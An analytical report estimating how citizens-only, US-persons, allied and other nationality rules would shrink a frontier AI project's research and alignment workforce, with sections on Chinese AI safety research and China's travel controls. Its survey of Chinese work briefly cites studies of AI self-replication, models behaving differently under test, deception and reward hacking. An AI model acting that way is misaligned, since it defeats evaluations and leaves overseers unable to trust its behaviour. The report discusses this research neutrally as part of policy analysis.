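NCSES divides foreign-born workers into temporary visa holders, permanent residents and naturalised citizens. The number of people a citizens-only or US-persons rule excludes depends on how quickly researchers move from one status to the next.

A foreign student with a new US doctorate in science or engineering can usually work for up to three years on the student visa. To stay longer, the graduate needs a work visa such as the H-1B, and then a green card. The law limits the natives of any one country to 7% of the green cards issued each year in the main family and employment categories. China and India have far more applicants than that limit allows, so people born there wait much longer than people born in most other countries. Because the limit applies by birthplace, a Canadian citizen born in Beijing generally joins the Chinese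 queue.

The wait also depends on the application category. Researchers with outstanding records can use a faster one, while an Indian-born applicant in the ordinary advanced-degree category can wait more than a decade. Waits change from month to month, and AI researchers are probably more likely than most applicants to qualify for the faster category. The waits in the estimate below are therefore assumptions rather than measured averages.

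After receiving a green card, most people must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, or three if they are married to a US citizen. Some never apply. Researchers from China and India have a reason not to, because neither country lets its citizens keep their nationality after naturalising elsewhere.

The immigration system also affects who stays long enough to naturalise. Sixty per cent of non-citizen AI PhDs in the United States reported difficulties with immigration, compared with 12% of those in other countries, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. More than half of those who had left the United States said immigration problems were relevant to their decision.

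### Why the youngest researchers are most affected

The median new PhD in computing is 30.8 years old, according to NCSES. If a researcher from China graduates at that age, then waits five years for a green card and six more for citizenship, she would become a US person at about 36 and a citizen at about 42. An Indian colleague who waits eight years for his green card and the same six for citizenship would become a citizen at about 45.

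A citizens-only rule would therefore remove few foreign-born researchers in their fifties and most of those in their early thirties. Years spent in the United States matter more than age, since a senior researcher hired from London at 45 starts the same process toward citizenship on arrival. But most foreign researchers arrive as students or soon after their doctorates, so age and time in the country usually rise together.

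The field is also growing, which makes its workforce younger. The 63 departments that reported to the Computing Research Association every year awarded 51% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020. Recent graduates therefore outnumber those from any earlier period, and they have had the least time to naturalise.

### Low, middle and high estimates

Researchers' origins can be converted into a non-citizen share with a simple formula:

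non-citizen share = sum over all origins of (share of staff with that origin × chance that such a person is not yet a citizen)

The same formula gives the share who are not US persons if the chance of having no green card replaces the chance of not being a citizen.

The chances rest on the simplifying assumption that a company's staff are spread evenly over their first 15 years of working in the United States. If researchers of Chinese origin need 5 years to get a green card and 6 more to become citizens, those in their first 11 years are non-citizens, or 73% of the group (11 ÷ 15). The 33% in their first 5 years are also not US persons. If citizenship takes longer than the period over which staff are spread, the chance of being a non-citizen is 100%.

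The low, middle and high cases use different inputs:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in the US / China / India / elsewhere | 45 / 25 / 10 / 20% | 34 / 35 / 10 / 21% | 30 / 40 / 10 / 20% |
| Years of US work over which staff are spread | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Years to a green card: China / India / elsewhere | 4 / 6 / 2 | 5 / 8 / 2 | 6 / 10 / 3 |
| Further years to citizenship | 5 | 6 | 7 |
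| Staff with US first degrees who are not citizens / not US persons | 3% / 2% | 5% / 3% | 8% / 5% |
| Result: not US citizens | 25% | 48% | 69% |
| Result: not US persons | 11% | 21% | 35% |

The middle case uses the American and Chinese shares from the 2025 conference data and the upper limit on India's share. The low case assumes fewer staff of Chinese origin, partway to The Economist's count for GPT-5, and the high case assumes more, partway to the leaked Meta list. The few non-citizens with American first degrees mostly came to the United States for college. Their assumed shares are below the 11% at graduation because some graduates have since naturalised or left.

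In the middle case, 48% of researchers are non-citizens. Researchers of Chinese origin account for 26 of those percentage points, those of Indian origin for 9, people from elsewhere for 11 and holders of American first degrees for 2. The stay-rate calculation from the doctorate data suggests that 55% of staff have foreign origins, compared with 66% in the conference data. Using the lower figure and keeping everything else the same, about 41% would be non-citizens and 18% would not be US persons.

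Time spent in the United States affects the non-citizen share more than that change in origins does. If staff members' time in the country is spread over 12 years and the other middle assumptions stay the same, the share rises from 48% to 58%. If it is spread over 20 years, the share falls to 36%. A company that has hired mostly new graduates since 2022 could therefore have a much higher non-citizen share than an older laboratory that recruits from the same universities.

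The model overcounts noncitizens by treating every researcher with a foreign first degree as a foreigner on arrival, including Americans who went to college abroad. It also assumes that everyone who stays eventually naturalises, which undercounts noncitizens because some keep their green cards for life. The estimates cover only staff in US offices, so they leave out people at laboratories such as Google DeepMind's in London, nearly all of whom a citizens-only rule would also exclude. A company could replace these assumptions with a count from its own personnel records, since US employers must check every new employee's right to work.

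## How much alignment research depends on foreign researchers?

Non-citizens probably make up about the same share of alignment researchers in the United States as of AI researchers in general, though the evidence is thinner. There appears to be no public survey of the nationality of alignment researchers at companies or in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The estimates for AI research as a whole rely on conference samples and doctorate records, which do not separate alignment from other subjects. The best substitutes are a rough headcount, the locations of the main organisations and counts of published papers.

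### A small field centred on Berkeley and London

In 2025 about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical safety questions. These figures come from an informal count, in which the total for each organisation was a personal guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A similar count in 2022 gave about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Technical safety also includes work outside alignment, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules, so on this count there were fewer than 600 alignment researchers in 2025.

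The count probably misses people, however. It includes about 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, while another estimate put the team above 40, and it leaves out staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Each update has also raised the totals for earlier years, partly because the method changed. If past corrections are a guide, the real number for 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. Even 1,200 would equal less than 5% of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

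Alignment research is a small field, so anyone it loses is hard to replace, especially senior researchers. People who run and hire for safety organisations say there are plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A rule that excluded a senior researcher would therefore also deprive the project of some of the junior staff that person could have trained.

Most of the best-known AI safety organisations are in or near Berkeley, California, or in London. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy models safely, are in Berkeley. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is in London, as are Google DeepMind's headquarters and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a July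 2026 trip, host Nathan Labenz says speakers in Beijing counted roughly sixteen shared workspaces and training centres for AI safety worldwide, and most wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

These locations show that a US project would need to recruit abroad, since much of the field works under British law and has no US immigration status, but they do not show researchers' citizenship. A British researcher on a three-month visit to Berkeley counts as American by location, and an American at Google DeepMind in London counts as British. London staff also come from many countries, so even a rule that admitted all British citizens would exclude an unknown number of them.

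Institutional affiliations also don't show the citizenship of the field's leaders. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a joint statement of research priorities for AI safety, lists the institutions of its 14 steering committee members but not their citizenship. Five members belong to organisations in China, four to organisations in the United States, three to organisations in Singapore and two to Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

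### How many alignment researchers in the US are not citizens?

We can estimate the non-citizen share of alignment researchers by adapting the previous section's model, which gave 48% for research staff in US offices. Alignment could differ from AI research at large in two ways, which would have opposite effects on this share.

Alignment researchers may be less likely than other AI researchers to come from China or India. Labenz traces nearly all of the Western field to small American nonprofits, which a few wealthy donors funded to pursue unpopular ideas. The field recruited through English-language forums and donor networks, so it may have drawn more heavily on the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries than computer science departments do. This is a plausible guess, but there are no data to test it. Company safety teams hire from the same doctoral programmes as everyone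 else, so their mix of nationalities is probably closer to that of AI research as a whole.

Alignment researchers are also likely to be newer to their jobs. The headcount implies that the technical field has grown by about 21% a year. If that growth has been steady and few people leave, the share of researchers who joined within the last five years is 1 − 1.21⁻⁵, or 61%, compared with the 33% the earlier model assumed. In that model, a newer workforce has a larger share of non-citizens.

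The table combines the two possibilities. It uses the waiting times from the earlier middle case, and the "fewer from China and India" rows assume that 50% of staff earned their first degrees in the United States, 15% in China, 5% in India and 30% elsewhere.

| Assumed workforce | Not US citizens | Not US persons |
|---|---|---|
| Same origins and experience as other AI researchers | 48% | 21% |
| Fewer from China and India, same experience | 34% | 13% |
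| Fewer from China and India, newer to the field | 44% | 24% |
| Same origins, newer to the field | 58% | 37% |

The last two rows are probably too high, because they assume that foreign researchers started working in the United States when they entered the field. Many moved into alignment from other AI jobs and had already begun waiting for a green card. Even so, in the second row, the most favourable to a nationality rule, about a third of US-based alignment researchers lack citizenship. Far fewer would fail a US-persons rule, especially if most of the foreigners come from countries with short green-card queues. If alignment researchers come from a different mix of countries than AI researchers in general, a ban on Chinese nationals could affect alignment less than the wider field, but that difference would protect it much less from a citizens-only rule.

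A frontier project could still use some work by the researchers it excluded, because much alignment research is public and outsiders can study models with released weights. It would lose any of their research that requires access to its unreleased models. It would also lose foreign specialists' informal help with odd results that it could not describe to outsiders.

### Who does alignment research in China?

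Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and promotes it in China, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 research groups behind a large share of them. According to Cognitive Revolution, the database showed a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Output therefore doubled roughly every 14 months from spring 2024 to mid-2026, though some of that growth must reflect the general expansion of Chinese AI publishing.

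Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. China's share of the combined total would be about half if the true figure is 50, and about 15% if it is 300. That range is too wide to pin down China's share, but most of it lies below 41%, the share of leading AI researchers who work in China. Chinese researchers therefore probably write a smaller share of the world's safety papers than of its AI papers. The comparison is loose because the two counts may use different definitions of "safety", and a paper count gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a new method.

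State-backed institutions do much of China's AI safety research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that one of them, Shanghai AI Lab, accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database, which would be five or six a month at the mid-2026 rate. The laboratory has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI, but it also trains its own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, also treat safety as one task among many.

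Universities and companies supply most of the rest. When an agent program called OpenClaw became popular in China in 2026, Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group published a framework for securing it, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool, and researchers from the communications academy, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed and patched a vulnerability. This suggests that Chinese groups can respond quickly to a practical security problem, though determining a model's goals takes a different skill.

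The companies that train China's best models publish less on safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, whose minor releases might also lack published results. Some firms show signs of change. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

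China's counterpart to the British and American government safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began work in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It adds few people to the total because, according to ChinaTalk, it is a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and similar institutions, with no budget or staff of its own. Its leaders include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

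### How much of this work duplicates Western research?

The 2024 report listed "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) as a growing subject, along with misuse of AI in biology and chemistry and tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Later papers added agents, deception and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Labenz found that many of these papers closely matched Western projects. The table gives his main pairings.

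| Chinese work | Subject | Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) | Whether an AI system can copy itself | Self-replication research at Palisade Research |
| *Evaluation Faking* (2025) | Whether models behave differently under test | Anthropic's work on models that recognise tests |
| *DeceptionBench* (2025) | How often models deceive in realistic situations | Apollo Research's work on deception |
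| *R²AI* (2025) | Making AI systems resistant and resilient as conditions change | The Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, which the paper cites |
| Talk at a Shanghai event (2026) | Isolating dangerous capabilities in one part of a model | A training method from AE Studio and Anthropic |

If Chinese groups mostly repeat Western projects, a joint project would gain fewer new ideas than their paper count suggests. Labenz saw the logos of METR, Redwood, Apollo and the UK institute on research slides at Tsinghua, and Shanghai AI Lab has used the UK institute's evaluation software, Inspect, according to AI Frontiers. Borrowing on this scale shows that these researchers could fit into a Western team quickly, but also that the team already knows many of the questions they work on.

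Repeating experiments has some value in a field that relies heavily on a few companies' tests of their own models. A Chinese group that repeats a deception test on a Chinese model can show whether the result depends on one company's training methods. But the group can publish that finding without taking part in a joint project, and the same is true of most results on released models.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. Labenz heard the talk in person and believed the Chinese team had reached the idea independently. He could not find a paper on it, however, and the team may have built on a related Western method that had been public since October 2024. If the work was independent, it is a small piece of evidence that the two communities would reach good ideas separately and that merging them would save time. If the team built on the Western method, the work shows how quickly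 Chinese researchers pick up published Western methods.

Some Chinese research covers areas that the Western groups in the table do not emphasise. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) studied attacks on the models that control robots, and about six months later *STRONG-VLA* presented a way to make such models more robust. Concordia's newsletters also describe work on safer protein-design models (*AI Safety in China #23*) and more realistic benchmarks (*AI Safety in China #24*). This research would matter to a project that put its models into robots or laboratories, but it would help less with the central question of alignment, which is whether a very capable system pursues its developers' aims when nobody is checking.

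The two communities also have different aims. Labenz found that Chinese researchers favoured systems that follow clear rules and comply reliably, while some Western developers, notably Anthropic, try to give a model a character of its own. He repeatedly asked whether anyone was basing alignment work on Confucian or other Chinese traditions, and found nobody. A joint project would therefore gain more people working on reliable compliance, but not necessarily a distinctively Chinese approach to a model's values.

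Language seems to be a modest obstacle to research and a larger one to the work around it. The papers in the table have English titles, and Concordia publishes in both languages. Chinese researchers also follow the Western debate closely, and one Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American safety discussion every day and reports on it. Far less information flows the other way. When Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety centre in July 2026, Labenz could find no English-language coverage of it. Machine translation handles papers well enough, so a joint project would benefit most from bilingual staff who can explain Chinese safety standards, company practices and unpublished results.

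### Few full-time jobs in AI safety

The number of Chinese papers probably understates how many people in China would like to do alignment research. A ChinaTalk writer who lived in Beijing met many ambitious people who wanted to work on AI safety full time but found almost no jobs for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money went to established causes such as health and education. Chinese law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A separate law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, so American donors cannot easily fund Chinese safety groups.

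A joint project with a large payroll would remove the shortage of money. It could hire graduates who would otherwise take ordinary industry jobs and do no alignment research, so their work would add to the total. But most of them would be junior and would need supervision from senior researchers, who are already scarce in Berkeley and London. The project would have to expand gradually, or its senior staff would spend much of their time on training.

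Many of the professors who lead Chinese safety research would have less reason to leave than a doctoral student would. They have permanent posts, students and standing with officials, and Labenz describes them as institutional people on institutional career tracks. Their government's priorities may also discourage them. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans could lose control of very advanced AI but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. President Xi Jinping gave the subject more weight in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. It is unclear from either position whether the state would welcome a professor's departure for a project in California.

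### China's controls on travel by AI staff

Chinese researchers who do want to go may need permission. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some leading AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to questions.

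The restrictions extended controls that China has for years placed on travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state firms and prominent university researchers. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, the authorities advised top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not ban visits. The new controls apply to founders, researchers and executives, whom officials choose by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. The Straits Times says it is unclear how many people the rules affect or which other roles officials might add.

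On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to some families. The spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Bloomberg noted that this was not a blanket travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. Two of its sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the family requirement, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The sources also expected Beijing to extend the list over time.

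Official rules overlap with these reports but do not fully confirm them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on exit and entry in July 2026 that took effect on 15 September. According to 黃, it allows officials to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export controls or technology transfer in ways that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. The requirement that researchers with clean records ask permission to leave still rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. It is probably accurate, because several sources described it and it fits China's earlier practice, but its exact scope remains uncertain.

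It is also unclear how many alignment researchers the controls cover. There are no reports that officials have singled them out, and much of China's safety research takes place in universities, where the older restrictions apply only to prominent people. A doctoral student who studies deception in open models may be free to leave. The controls are more likely to affect someone at DeepSeek or Alibaba who works on the safety of an unreleased frontier model, because that person also knows how the company trained it. A joint project would want both researchers, and the one from the company would bring knowledge that is hard to find in published papers.

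How much China's travel controls matter depends on which rule the project adopts. An American project that admitted Chinese nationals after individual vetting would have no agreement with Beijing, so it could recruit only people already abroad and people whom Chinese officials allowed to leave. A joint project would have Beijing's consent, and Beijing would presumably approve travel for the staff it wanted to send. The permit system would then give Beijing a say in who joined. It could hold back its best model trainers, send people it trusted politically, or refuse a second trip to a researcher who came home on holiday. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested that Chinese talent returning from abroad might now be making "one way journeys".

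The controls could also lead some people to leave China sooner. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important. If many chose to leave, more young Chinese researchers would enter American and British universities, and a few years later some would join alignment teams there. Whether a frontier project could hire them would depend on its nationality rule.

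A joint project could avoid some of these problems by keeping Chinese researchers in China and sharing work between sites. The Singapore Consensus shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on research priorities without changing jobs, and the Tsinghua centre hopes to exchange students and visiting researchers with foreign groups. Sharing papers, tests and evaluation software requires little trust, but sharing an unreleased model requires far more, because a site in Beijing would need the model's weights to study its internal workings.

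## How much talent would each rule lose or gain?

Of every 100 leading AI researchers now working in the United States, a citizens-only rule would probably keep 50 to 60, and a ban on Chinese nationals about 75. Research output would fall by less than headcount, perhaps by 15% to 25% under the citizens-only rule, unless the excluded group included several of the few most important researchers. A joint project could recruit from by far the largest pool, but nobody knows how many of those researchers would join.

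### A worked estimate for 100 researchers

The estimate starts with 100 researchers at US institutions and makes six assumptions:

1. Thirty-five took their first degrees in the United States, 35 in China and 30 elsewhere, roughly the proportions that The Economist found among NeurIPS authors in 2025.
2. All 35 with American first degrees are US citizens.
3. Of the other 65, a third have become US citizens, a third hold green cards and a third have temporary visas. The split is the same for people from China and from elsewhere.
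4. Half of the 30 from elsewhere come from countries on the allied list.
5. Anyone who has not become a US citizen is still a national of the country of his or her first degree.
6. Nobody fails vetting, quits in protest or turns down a job because of the rule.

The thirds simplify the middle estimate of researchers' citizenship, in which about 30% of foreign-origin staff are citizens, 40% hold green cards and 30% have neither. Each rule then needs one line of arithmetic:

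- **Rule 1, US citizens only:** 35 + (65 × 1/3) ≈ 57
- **Rule 2, US persons only:** 35 + (65 × 2/3) ≈ 78
- **Rule 3, US and allied citizens:** 57 citizens + half of the 20 non-citizens from elsewhere ≈ 67
- **Rule 4, no Chinese nationals:** 100 − (35 × 2/3) ≈ 77
- **Rule 5, individual vetting:** 100
- **Rule 6, joint project:** 100

Under the sixth assumption, vetting loses no researchers. A real scheme would reject some people, but it would have to reject 23 in every 100 to lose as many researchers as a ban on Chinese nationals.

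Rules 2 and 4 exclude almost the same number of people, though not all the same people. The US-persons rule removes everyone on a temporary visa, about 12 people from China and 10 from elsewhere. The ban on Chinese nationals removes 23 people, half of whom have green cards. It therefore excludes slightly more staff than the ban on all foreign persons, although it sounds narrower.

Green cards also explain why the allied rule keeps fewer people than the US-persons rule. The allied rule admits Canadians and Germans on work visas, but excludes permanent residents from China and other countries not on the list. If a project admitted both US persons and allied citizens, it would keep 83 of the 100 instead of 67.

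### Other estimates of citizenship and origin

The next table repeats the calculation with the low, middle and high citizenship estimates, each with its own mix of origins and green card waiting times. It also treats India separately, because India supplies about 10 of the 30 researchers from elsewhere. If India is not counted as an ally, three-quarters of the other 20 would have to come from allied states for allies to make up half of the 30. The last two columns use the mix of origins that alignment teams might have, with fewer people from China and India.

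| Researchers kept out of 100 | Starting case | Low | Middle | High | Alignment mix | Alignment mix, newer staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US citizens only | 57 | 75 | 52 | 31 | 66 | 56 |
| 2. US persons only | 78 | 89 | 79 | 65 | 87 | 76 |
| 3. US and allied citizens | 67 | 80 | 61 | 43 | 78 | 74 |
| 3, with India on the list | 73 | 86 | 70 | 53 | 83 | 78 |
| 4. No Chinese nationals | 77 | 89 | 74 | 60 | 89 | 87 |
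| 5. Individual vetting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6. Joint project | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

"Low", "middle" and "high" refer to the share of non-citizens, so the high column has the fewest people left. The number left under the citizens-only rule ranges from 31 to 75 across the columns, a bigger difference than between any two nationality rules within one column. In the high case, all of the company's staff started work in the United States within the past 12 years. None of its Chinese or Indian researchers has had time to naturalise, so a citizens-only rule leaves it with little more than its American graduates. An older laboratory could lose a quarter of its staff under the same rule.

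The mix of origins matters less. With citizenship still split into thirds, the citizens-only rule leaves 54 researchers using the mix MacroPolo found at US institutions in 2019, and 58 using its 2022 mix. The ban on Chinese nationals is more sensitive to the mix, excluding 18 researchers in the 2019 case and 25 in the 2022 case, because China's share grew while the share from other foreign countries fell. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called the same shift a growing American dependence on China.

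The assumption that half of the others come from allied states is harder to test. In 2019, 42 of every 100 researchers came from neither the United States nor China. Of these, Sheehan and Zhuang count 11 with first degrees from Europe, 11 with first degrees from India, and 20 from everywhere else, including allies such as Canada and South Korea. If only the Europeans qualified, about a quarter of the others would count as allied and rule 3 would keep 62 people in the starting case. If the researchers from India and half of the remaining 20 also qualified, it would keep about 72.

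### The effect on alignment teams

If alignment teams have a smaller share of people from China and India than other AI teams, a ban on Chinese nationals would remove only 11 to 13 of every 100 members, about half the loss in the middle case. A citizens-only rule would still remove 34 to 44.

The allied rule also does better here, because many of the foreigners would come from outside China and India. If all of those others came from allied countries, the rule would keep about 80 people in either alignment column. That assumption is optimistic but not absurd, since the field grew up around Berkeley and London. If alignment teams have the same origins as everyone else, the middle column applies to them too.

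### Researchers who work outside the United States

The allied rule and the joint project would also allow recruiting people who now work abroad. A chart in The Economist's analysis counts leading researchers by the country where they work. Its totals add up to about 5,800, more than the nearly 4,000 authors in the sample, so only the ratios between countries are safe to use. For every 100 researchers in the United States, the chart shows 119 in China and about 100 in the rest of the world. South Korea, Britain, Germany and Canada together have 46. The other NATO members in the chart, with Japan, Australia and New Zealand, bring the allied total to 72.

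| Rule | Kept in the US | Eligible abroad | Total if all of them joined | Total if one in ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US citizens only | 57 | Not counted | 57 | 57 |
| 2. US persons only | 78 | Not counted | 78 | 78 |
| 3. US and allied citizens | 67 | 72 | 139 | 74 |
| 4. No Chinese nationals | 77 | 100 | 177 | 87 |
| 5. Individual vetting | 100 | 219 | 319 | 122, or 110 if nobody left China |
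| 6. Joint project | 100 | 219 | 319 | 122 |

The totals that assume everyone would join are very loose upper bounds, because most people with a good job in Seoul or Munich would not move even if they were eligible. The one-in-ten column is only an illustration, since there is no survey of how many would. The allied pool also includes many students, and it counts Chinese and Indian citizens at British universities, whom rule 3 would bar.

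Under the allied rule, the project loses 33 of the original 100 in the starting case, so it would have to recruit 46% of all the leading researchers in allied countries to make up the loss. In the middle case it would need 55%. Even this comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because a project that vetted people individually could hire the same Koreans and Britons and keep its Chinese staff. An alliance might attract foreign recruits through laboratories in London or Seoul, or through government money, but the citizenship rule itself would not bring in any of them.

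Rules 5 and 6 have the same ceiling because neither excludes anyone by nationality. In practice, a joint project with Beijing's consent would probably have access to many more of the 119 than an American project that only vetted people, because of China's travel controls.

Some researchers in China would add to the talent that American laboratories can already recruit. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, held a degree from outside China. American laboratories have had little chance to hire such people, since most of their foreign staff arrive through American graduate schools.

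Others have already worked abroad and gone home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Early-career returnees told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours at Chinese firms. A joint project in California would have to overcome those attractions unless it also had a site in China.

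Counting students also inflates China's numbers. Excluding them at the rates Digital Science found would shrink China's 119 to about 63 working researchers and the American 100 to 70. Those rates come from a broader count of active AI researchers, so they may not fit NeurIPS authors exactly.

### From headcount to output

A project that loses 43% of its researchers does not necessarily lose 43% of its research. A simple formula allows for this:

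output = headcount^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how strongly output depends on the number of people. At λ = 1, every researcher adds the same amount. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 41% and halving it cuts output by 29%. λ is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating and wait for the same computers. The project also keeps its computers when people leave, so each remaining researcher can run more experiments.

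The table applies the formula to the starting case:

| Rule | Headcount kept | Output lost at λ = 1 | Output lost at λ = 0.5 | Output lost at λ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US citizens only | 57% | 43% | 25% | 17% |
| 2. US persons only | 78% | 22% | 11% | 8% |
| 3. US and allied citizens | 67% | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| 4. No Chinese nationals | 77% | 23% | 12% | 8% |

At λ = 0.5, the citizens-only rule would reduce output by 44% with the high citizenship estimate and by 13% with the low one.

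No one has measured λ for a frontier laboratory. The nearest evidence comes from arguments about how much AI progress would speed up if staff worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If 5^λ = 2, then λ = ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.43. According to the same post, researchers would need to work about eight times as fast under the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies a λ of 0.33. The post also criticises an estimate by Anthropic that seems to imply they would need to work about 40 times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.19. With these three values, the citizens-only rule would reduce output by 22%, 17% or 10%.

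METR's 11-week study in 2026 of how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic is a real case to check these guesses against. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model.

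If staff had really been 12 times as productive all year, λ would be about 0.26 (ln 1.9 ÷ ln 12). If they had been 6 times as productive, it would be 0.36, and at 3 times, 0.58. The higher values of λ are more believable because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the figure of 12 applies only to the newest model. These estimates assume that AI caused the whole speed-up, which is a slightly stronger claim than METR made.

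These figures describe the effect of making researchers faster rather than adding more of them. Faster researchers need no extra meetings and duplicate less work, so λ is probably smaller for headcount than for speed. But the figures also describe adding labour when computing power is the main constraint. When a project loses labour, people become scarcer relative to computers, and each departure reduces output more than the last. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A λ between 0.33 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, which implies that a citizens-only rule would reduce output by about a sixth to a quarter.

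The formula also describes a project that has settled down after the change. The loss would be greater in the first months, because people would leave experiments half finished and the remaining staff would have to work out what their former colleagues knew.

### Losing a few exceptional people

The calculations so far count every researcher equally, though their contributions clearly differ. Suppose 5 of the 100 each contribute as much as ten ordinary colleagues. The group then contributes as much as 145 ordinary researchers (95 + 5 × 10), and the effect of a rule depends heavily on how many of those five it excludes.

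A citizens-only rule that keeps 57 people might keep all five or none of them:

| Citizens-only rule | Share of research capacity kept | Output lost at λ = 1 | Output lost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all five | 70% | 30% | 16% |
| Keeps a proportionate number | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| Keeps none | 39% | 61% | 37% |

If each of the five has the same 43% chance of being a non-citizen as everyone else, the rule has a 38% chance of excluding at least three of them. The chance that it excludes all five is under 2%, and the chance that it excludes none is about 6%. A project could therefore do a careful headcount before adopting the rule and still misjudge what it would lose.

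The researchers companies compete hardest to hire may also differ from the rest. Most of Meta's first named hires, for example, were born in China. If three of a project's five best people were Chinese nationals, a ban on Chinese nationals would remove 35% of research capacity instead of 23%, although it would exclude the same number of people. Waivers for exceptional people would avoid much of this loss if someone could identify them in advance and the government granted the waivers quickly.

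A citizens-only rule would mostly spare researchers with long careers in the United States and remove younger ones who have not yet shown how good they are. That loss would not appear in any list of a project's best researchers.

### Does the cost fall as AI does more of the research?

If AI systems soon do most AI research, the citizenship of the human staff may hardly matter. The best public measurement of how much of this research AI already does comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

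Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had reached AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds was still at AL3, where people direct the AI closely.

The grades need some caution because Claude assigned them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. A bias in that model would affect every grade, but it would affect the rise since February less if Anthropic used the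 same method in both months.

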